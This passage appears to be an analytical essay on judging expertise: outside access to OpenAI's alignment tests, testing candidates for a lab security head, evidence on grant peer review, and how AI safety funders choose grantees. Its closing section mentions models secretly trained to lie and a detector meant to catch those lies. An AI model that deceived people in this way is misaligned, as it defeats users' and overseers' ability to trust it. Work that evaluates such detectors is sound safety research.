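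OpenAI has since invited METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work on its premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication set out in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

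Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, without payment. OpenAI approves each reviewer, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include the most capable ones. But it controls the rest of its report and may disclose which requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

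A lab leader who hires an outside team could copy the last two terms. A list of refused requests shows a lay reader where evidence is missing, and giving the board the full report prevents the executives under review from quietly suppressing it.

### The chief executive's search

The chief executive has three finalists, but he should decide what the job is before he considers them further. He can write one page on what the lab most needs to protect, which attackers it expects, and what the head of security may do without asking him. That last item is easy to leave out. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety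 and acts promptly on reported problems. If the account is right, the company already employed people who could see the danger, and finding more of them would not have helped.

The chief executive needs an adviser to write the questions and mark the answers. A recruiter usually earns a fee only when the client hires someone, and a security company has products to sell, so a better choice is someone who has spent years investigating breaches at other companies, does not want the job, and will take a fixed fee. Investigators learn which defences failed and how, so they get much of the feedback that defenders lack. To find one, the chief executive could ask the heads of several companies that have had a breach whom they called and whether they would call that person again.

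A lab leader who has found two promising advisers can test their expertise. He pays each to spend two days with the lab's engineers and then list, in order, the five most likely ways for a thief to reach the model weights. He seals both lists and hires a testing firm to attack the lab without seeing them. Afterward, he compares the lists with the route the testers took. He can remove the names and ask the testers to decide whether an entry matches their route.

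If a good adviser would list the route the testers found 70% of the time and a poor one 20%, a match is 3.5 times as likely from a good adviser. It raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 78%. A miss lowers that chance, but the lab should let the adviser demonstrate any hole the testers overlooked. These figures are guesses, but the lab also gets a list of real holes to close.

The adviser now writes six interview questions with rating scales, and a half-day exercise. The exercise should describe a fictional lab so that the three finalists don't learn the real one's weaknesses. Each finalist receives a network plan, a day's logs and a budget that covers about a third of the measures a cautious person might want. They have to say what they would buy, what they would leave out and why. The limited budget prevents candidates from simply asking for more controls.

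The adviser planted signs of an intruder in the logs. The exercise also includes a question that nobody could answer from the logs, such as how the intruder first got in. A good finalist should say what further evidence they would need to answer it.

The bluffer may do well in the interview but badly with the logs. The finalist who is honest but mistaken is harder to catch, because he has real experience and may find the intruder quickly. The exercise therefore has to include a threat that his old employer never faced. If he spent ten years keeping criminals out of a shop's payment system, the adviser can ask him about an employee who is authorized to use the model weights and wants to sell them.

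The finalists will offer referees who like them. With the finalists' consent, the chief executive should also speak to people he has chosen himself, such as an engineer whose work the finalist slowed down. He can ask when the finalist last gave a warning that nobody wanted to hear, and what happened next. He can also ask whether the finalist's employer ever asked outsiders to attack its systems, what they found, and how soon the finalist fixed it. Five years without a breach are much stronger evidence of the finalist's skill if a capable team tried to break in every year.

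Years of experience, famous employers and an easy manner should count for almost nothing at this stage. A lack of known breaches should count for just as little unless someone was looking for them. The professional certificates don't help distinguish the finalists, because all three have them.

Suppose one of three finalists has genuine expertise, and each is equally likely to be that person before any testing. If a good result on the exercise has a diagnostic value of 2.7, a top interview score 2 and a good account from the referees 1.5, the combined value is about 8 (2.7 × 2 × 1.5). A finalist who does well on all three would have about an 80% chance of being the genuine expert. The true figure is probably lower, because the same adviser wrote the exercise and the interview questions, and a blind spot of his would affect both.

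That leaves a considerable risk, so the contract should let the chief executive keep testing. It can state that the chief executive will commission the break-in tests himself, that the testers will send their full report to the board, and that the head of security may delay a release until the board has heard his reasons for the delay. A finalist may have a good reason to object to the tests, such as a fear that an unannounced attack will disrupt customers, and the chief executive can ask him to propose safer terms.

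If all three do badly, the chief executive could pay the adviser to run security two days a week, starting with the holes the testers found, and reopen the search using the same exercise with new logs.

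## Grant review studies and the choice of AI safety grantees

A lab can watch a new head of security at work, but a philanthropist usually has to judge applicants from a written proposal. Public funders ask several specialists to read and score each proposal. They have kept these scores for decades, so researchers can check whether reviewers agree and whether the projects they scored highly did well. Almost none of this evidence comes from AI safety. Review probably works less well there, because alignment researchers disagree so much about which methods are worth trying.

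### How far reviewers agree

In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published an experiment in which 43 scientists reviewed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers had to distinguish among good proposals, which is the hardest part of reviewing.

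In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of applications. They used 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to estimate *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Reliability would be 1 if scores depended only on the application. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29.

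Averaging several reviews helps. If one review has reliability r, then:

reliability of the average of k reviews = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At the Research Council of Norway, the reliability of a single review (r) was 0.23, which rises to 0.47 for three reviews combined and 0.60 for five. Researchers commonly regard 0.75 as good. Reaching that level would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application, depending on the funder, and few funders could find that many.

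Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists in an application's field to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice more things to argue about, or funders may send them the hardest cases. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Correcting for reviewers' habitual harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. A funder who can afford three reviews would probably do better to pay for more reading time than to search for reviewers with the right temperament.

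### Whether scores predict results

In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the NIH's peer-review scores for more than 130,000 grants with the grants' results. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. The association held when they controlled for the applicants' earlier publications and grants. Many people took this as vindicating peer review.

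Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores too poor to be funded today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, the range within which the NIH now has to choose. Within that range, the score explained about 1% of the variation in results. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% under random selection. Even among the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

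The top 2% did earn clearly more citations than the rest. Reviewers may be able to recognise outstanding proposals, or famous scientists may attract both high scores and citations.

Both analyses have limits for anyone funding AI safety work. Citations measure attention, and researchers can cite a deception detector heavily for years before anyone discovers that it misses most lies. Neither analysis could track the proposals that the NIH rejected, so neither shows how many good projects the NIH missed.

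### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran a more direct test in 2014 and 2021. Its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, and in 2021 they did not tell the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the outcomes for 882 papers in 2021. The last column shows the results expected if the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random.

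| Verdict | Papers | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both committees accepted | 99 | 45 |
| Only one accepted | 203 | 310 |
| Neither accepted | 580 | 527 |

The committees did much better than chance, but each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A rejected paper had a 15% chance of getting in on a second try. The results from 2014 were similar. The bottom row makes the committees look slightly more consistent than they were, because it includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Excluding those papers raises the disagreement rate from 23% to 27%.

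The two committees agreed least about the best work. One chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention, the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. So even if every reviewer loved a proposal, a donor can't rule out that another set of reviewers might all have disliked it.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) suggests that the level of disagreement at NeurIPS is not unusual. It used scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate pairs of committees with three reviewers each. The simulated disagreement for 2021 matched that found in the NeurIPS experiment.

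### Catching weak work and ranking strong work

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often that year's papers had been cited. Scores had no relationship with citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers that were published elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

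This fits the NIH results. Li and Agha found a signal in review scores because their data included weaker grants, and most of it disappeared when Fang and colleagues looked only at strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

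Some of that last gap would arise by chance. If two reviewers each approved a quarter of applications at random, the second would agree with 75% of the first's rejections but only 25% of the first's approvals. The pattern is still credible, because it also appears in the citation data.

Strong work may not have a correct ranking. The NeurIPS organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, and the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time. They had the same information about the papers, so they presumably valued different things.

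Reviewers are best at finding reasons a project might fail, so the philanthropist could ask three specialists to name the most likely one for each project and send their answers to each team. If a team cannot answer a serious objection, she has a good reason to say no. If both proposals survive, she will learn very little by paying a fourth specialist to say which is better.

### Drawing lots

Funders who accept that reviewers cannot rank strong proposals can use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers reject proposals with serious faults and the funder draws at random from the rest until the money runs out. *Research Funding* argues for this at the NIH, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a partial lottery for its Explorer Grants.

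A lottery saves reviewers' time and gives applicants no reason to polish a proposal that already meets the standard. Because the winners are chosen at random, a funder who follows both winners and losers can also learn what the grants achieved.

When funders don't award grants by lottery, they can mistake luck for merit for years. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Thijs Bol and colleagues of young Dutch researchers whose review scores fell just above or just below the line for a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Better research done with the first grant did not explain the gap, though part of it arose because the losers applied less often. Past grants on a team's CV are therefore weaker evidence of merit than they appear.

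The main drawback of a lottery is that it ignores what little information the scores contain. Choosing 58% of the better projects is preferable to choosing 50%, if the funder has already paid for the reviews. A reasonable compromise is to fund the rare proposal that every reviewer considers outstanding and draw lots for the others.

Drawing lots also doesn't keep imitators out. If only 1 in 4 of the proposals that pass review comes from genuine experts, three-quarters of the money will, on average, go to imitators. The philanthropist could toss a coin between her two teams, but only once she has good reason to think both are competent.

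### Proposals written with AI

A reviewer who catches faults in a proposal learns about its author only if the author wrote it, and AI models now help with much of the writing. In December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues published a study in *Science* of about two million preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. More complex prose went with a better chance of later publication among papers apparently written without AI, but with a worse chance among papers that seemed to have had AI help. The study covered papers, not grant proposals, and had to infer who had used AI. Still, it gives reviewers a good reason to stop giving credit for sophisticated writing, which may now count against a paper.

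Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to respond by giving more weight to early results, established partners and past delivery. These are better evidence than style, but they depend on who received money before. Trattner and LaRosa suggest small preparation grants for good questions that nobody can yet study. A safety funder could pay a newcomer for three months' work and judge the result, instead of asking for a track record the newcomer has had no money to build.

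AI also makes applications easier to produce. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports high application volumes and falling success rates at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. He attributes this partly to AI and partly to tighter finances, which leave more researchers competing for fewer grants.

In September 2026 UKRI announced eight changes, to begin in October. It wants to reduce processing times by at least half by 2031. Several of the changes would suit a private donor too:

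- UKRI will interview applicants for riskier awards, which can reveal that an applicant does not understand his own proposal.
- In *distributed peer review*, applicants score one another's proposals. This supplies as many reviewers as applicants, but each may gain by marking down a rival, so the funder should have people score proposals that are not competing with theirs.
- Staff will try rejecting some weak applications before specialists see them.
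- UKRI will limit how many applications some institutions can submit. Salmon notes a risk that universities will choose badly, since they may have less experience of selecting proposals.

UKRI also plans to run an AI system on old applications and compare its decisions with those made by people. The NeurIPS figures show that a simple rate of agreement could be misleading. The two human committees agreed on 77% of papers, but a program that rejected every paper would also have agreed with a committee 77% of the time, because committees rejected 77% of papers. UKRI would learn more by counting how many successful projects the AI system would have turned away.

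The research network CRANE used AI to screen grant proposals without waiting for such a trial. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported on 25 September that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals in the network's cybersecurity call before any person read them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE had promised by 5 October to review all of the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

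The backlash does not show that the tool chose badly. If CRANE hides the tool's verdicts from the new reviewers until they have finished, the second review could show how many of the proposals it rejected people would have funded. A donor who wants to use AI to screen proposals could have a person read a random tenth of the rejected ones.

### How AI safety funders delegate judgement

Most AI safety money passes through a few evaluators. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He had just left Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, after two and a half years on its AI governance team.

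At Coefficient, a grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues to approve. The grantmaker can also make the second half of the money depend on milestones, or ask the applicants to change their plan. Some grantmakers spend much of their time writing plans for projects that nobody has proposed and looking for people to carry them out. Because they chose the idea themselves, they have to judge only the person.

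The donor trusts Coefficient, and its leaders trust the grantmaker, who relies on specialists for much of what he knows. Hazell observes that a grant that seems obviously good to someone who has spent months on a topic may not seem so to the chief executive who approves it.

A grantmaker needs skill to rely on specialists well. Two leading specialists may give him contradictory answers when tens of millions of dollars are at stake. He has to ask each how the proposed method is supposed to work, put the other's objections to them, and judge the replies rather than choose the specialist he likes more. He also has to notice when a specialist answers a slightly different question, such as whether a method is interesting when he asked whether this team can make it work. His technical background makes this easier, so he is less of a novice than the philanthropist, though he may know much less than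 the people he funds.

Technical grantmakers are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, has said that this shortage held back its funding, but also that it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Hazell saw plausible proposals fail or wait because nobody had time to examine them. A rejection from Coefficient is therefore weak evidence against a team, and the philanthropist should ask what reason Coefficient gave.

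Hazell met fewer grifters than he had expected and found most applicants honest. This is some reassurance that bluffers are uncommon, though he could count only the ones he noticed. It does not show how many applicants were sincere but wrong.

The Long-Term Future Fund works more like a committee. It accepts applications all year. One fund manager investigates each application, the other managers score it, and the fund awards the grant if the average score is high enough.

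The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, uses a method called the *S-process*. Each evaluator states how valuable it would be to give each applicant another dollar, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. Suppose an evaluator with $200,000 to give rates the first $200,000 for team A at 10 points per dollar, anything beyond that at 4, and the first $200,000 for team B at 6. The money goes to team A, unless another evaluator has already given team A that much, in which case it goes to team B. The donors see the evaluators' reasoning and decide how much money each evaluator directs.

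### Opening the process to new donors

Lightcone Commons offers a version of this process to any donor. Its makers, who run the online forum LessWrong, say their earlier software has helped distribute more than $100 million. A donor can read the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money, and can simulate where her money would go if she followed a particular evaluator. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $2 million and another $6 million, they pay $100,000 and $300,000 of a $400,000 grant.

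In Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, applicants answer three open questions about their work, their plans for the money and the people involved, and add some practical details. They can edit the application after submitting it. A short form gives applicants less reason to polish their prose but leaves more of the investigation to the evaluators. Lightcone also arranges debates between evaluators and keeps records so that donors can judge whose recommendations to trust.

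An evaluator earns 2% of the money donors choose to allocate through him, or $40,000 on a grant budget of $2 million. He earns the same whether the grants succeed or fail, so the fee rewards him for winning donors' confidence. The open records show how well an evaluator argues, and they could correct this incentive only if somebody later checks what the grantees achieved.

### One enthusiast or several

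These funders handle disagreement between evaluators differently. Averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. The S-process can fund a project that one evaluator loves and the others would refuse, which may suit a field where nobody can rank the best ideas.

Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants are genuine experts and the rest are imitators. Five evaluators judge them independently, and each is enthusiastic about 40% of the experts and 10% of the imitators.

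| Enthusiasts needed for a grant | Genuine experts funded (of 10) | Imitators funded (of 90) | Share of grantees who are genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 9.2 | 36.9 | 20% |
| Two | 6.6 | 7.3 | 47% |
| Three | 3.2 | 0.8 | 80% |

The one-enthusiast rule misses almost no genuine experts, but it lets in four imitators for each genuine expert because an imitator has five chances to impress an evaluator. The rule works much better after a strict test has removed most imitators. If only 10 of the 90 imitators remained, 69% of the grantees would be genuine. These figures are invented. A second enthusiast adds less evidence if the evaluators have the same friends or funders.

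### Reviews in public

Donors can now read some evaluators' opinions without joining any scheme. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, runs a public database of AI safety grants called Trace. One page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, covers a charity that trains reporters. The page lists about $26 million from 11 funders, 89% of it from Coefficient, and reproduces three signed reviews.

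Some of the reviews are more informative than others. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that several of the charity's reporters had interviewed him, and that they had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. He could check this himself because they were writing about his work. Marcus Abramovitch gave some reasons of his own, including a conversation of about 90 minutes with the charity's director, but he also called Hobbhahn's grant "a great sign", which adds nothing to Hobbhahn's own praise. Zvi Mowshowitz marked his confidence as medium and said he was not sure the area needed more investment.

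Public records also help a donor see how much a team depends on one source of money. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how badly that would hurt safety funders who own their shares. One person Chen consulted reported a 10% estimate from Claude and would, if anything, have guessed higher. The philanthropist made her fortune from such shares, so if she promises a team a second year of funding, she should set the money aside now. If a project stops because its funder ran out of money, she also learns nothing about the team's ability.

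### Scoring old grants

An evaluator's track record would be the best guide to future recommendations, but hardly anyone has scored past AI safety grants. In the best-known attempt, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked up in 2021 what had become of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half had gone as well as expected or better and about a quarter had gone worse than expected. He found too little information to judge the rest.

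That is a respectable result for a fund that backs speculative projects, but it rests on one person's judgement. Sempere did not score the applicants the fund rejected, so his review cannot show whether the fund's managers chose better than a lottery would have.

Funders publish their successes more often than their failures. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive on a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a five-fellow summer programme that grew into MATS. The example is impressive, but a donor also needs to know how many similar grants failed. Hazell says many of the other successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders cannot check them.

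Examples of failed grants are harder to find. In November 2026, Young (2026) asked which grants from 2022 had done the most harm (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*). In 2022, the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave many individuals budgets to hand out as they saw fit. Young thought the field might be entering a similar period. He asked for concrete examples but warned people that they were writing in public. Having to answer publicly is probably one reason such lists are rare.

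Even with full information, people may disagree about what counts as success. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), an alignment researcher praised colleagues who had pursued ambitious ideas that did not work out, though he was uncomfortable listing them without a more thorough analysis. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that he was glad people had tried one such programme, but thought much of interpretability had probably harmed the field by occupying people who could have done something better. Someone who shares that view would give the philanthropist's detector team a low score even if its detector worked well.

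A funder can avoid part of this problem by recording forecasts before she pays. For each grant, the evaluator could give the probability that the team will reach a stated result within a year. The funder can then score those forecasts without deciding whether the whole line of research was worthwhile. She should ask for the same forecasts about teams she turns down, since some will find money elsewhere.

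The evidence on grant review is not much stronger in medicine. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a review by Cochrane, which summarises medical research, that found "little empirical evidence" on the effects of grant peer review.

### The philanthropist's $2 million

The philanthropist has three main options. She can choose a team herself, hand the decision to one evaluator, or divide the money between several evaluators and score them later.

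Suppose the funder would get 25% of her money to genuine experts if she called the professors who endorsed the two teams and then chose alone. A good evaluator, who may also consider other teams, would get 60% of it to them, and a poor one 15%. She cannot tell which kind she has found, so she gives each a 50% chance.

Now suppose she tests two evaluators by giving each $250,000 to spend on five small grants. A specialist later judges the results without knowing who recommended each project. He rates 70% of the projects recommended by genuine experts as successful, and 30% of those recommended by imitators. The evaluator with more successes directs the remaining $1.5 million.

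| Plan | Average amount that reaches genuine experts |
| --- | --- |
| She chooses alone | $500,000 |
| One untested evaluator | $750,000 |
| Two untested evaluators with $1 million each | $750,000 |
| Two evaluators, scored after $500,000 | $820,000 |
| One evaluator who has passed a test | $1 million |

If a funder divides her money among evaluators without scoring them, the average result stays the same, but an extreme result becomes less likely because she loses less if one evaluator turns out to have poor judgment.

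Scoring adds only about $70,000, and the specialist's fee could take much of that. If one evaluator is good and the other poor, the good one will be ahead after five grants each only 71% of the time, counting ties as half, and about 88% of the time after 20 grants each. A single donor with $2 million can't sensibly make that many grants, but donors who pool their records can.

In the last row, the philanthropist runs a known-answer test before she funds anyone. She pays a specialist to write three realistic proposals and plant a fatal fault in one. The fault might be that a team tested its detector on the same lies it used to build it. She then asks each evaluator to name the most serious weakness in each proposal. If the success rates are the same as in the chief executive's test of his advisers, naming the planted fault raises the chance that an evaluator is good from 50% to 78%. She can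 keep testing people until one succeeds.

The $1 million figure is probably too optimistic. The test measures whether someone can catch a fault, and the peer-review studies suggest that people who are good at catching faults may still be unable to pick the best of several sound projects. The test does protect her from evaluators who cannot catch faults, and it costs far less than a year of bad grants.

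She can then ask the evaluator who passed to consider her two proposals alongside anything else he would recommend, and to tell her if he would fund neither. Suppose he favours the detector team and she gives it a 50% chance of being genuine. She could pay $400,000 for the first eight months and promise the other $1.6 million if the detector succeeds in a test. The test would use models that an outsider has secretly trained, and the detector would have to find lies that a person chatting with the same models misses. If 80% of genuine teams and 30% of imitators would succeed, a success raises the chance that the team is genuine to 73%. If the team fails, she can give the remaining $1.6 million to someone else.

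This arrangement does not suit slower or purely theoretical projects. She could cut the promised sum to $1.4 million and set aside $200,000 for them. If three specialists find no serious fault in several of these proposals, she may as well choose among them by lottery.
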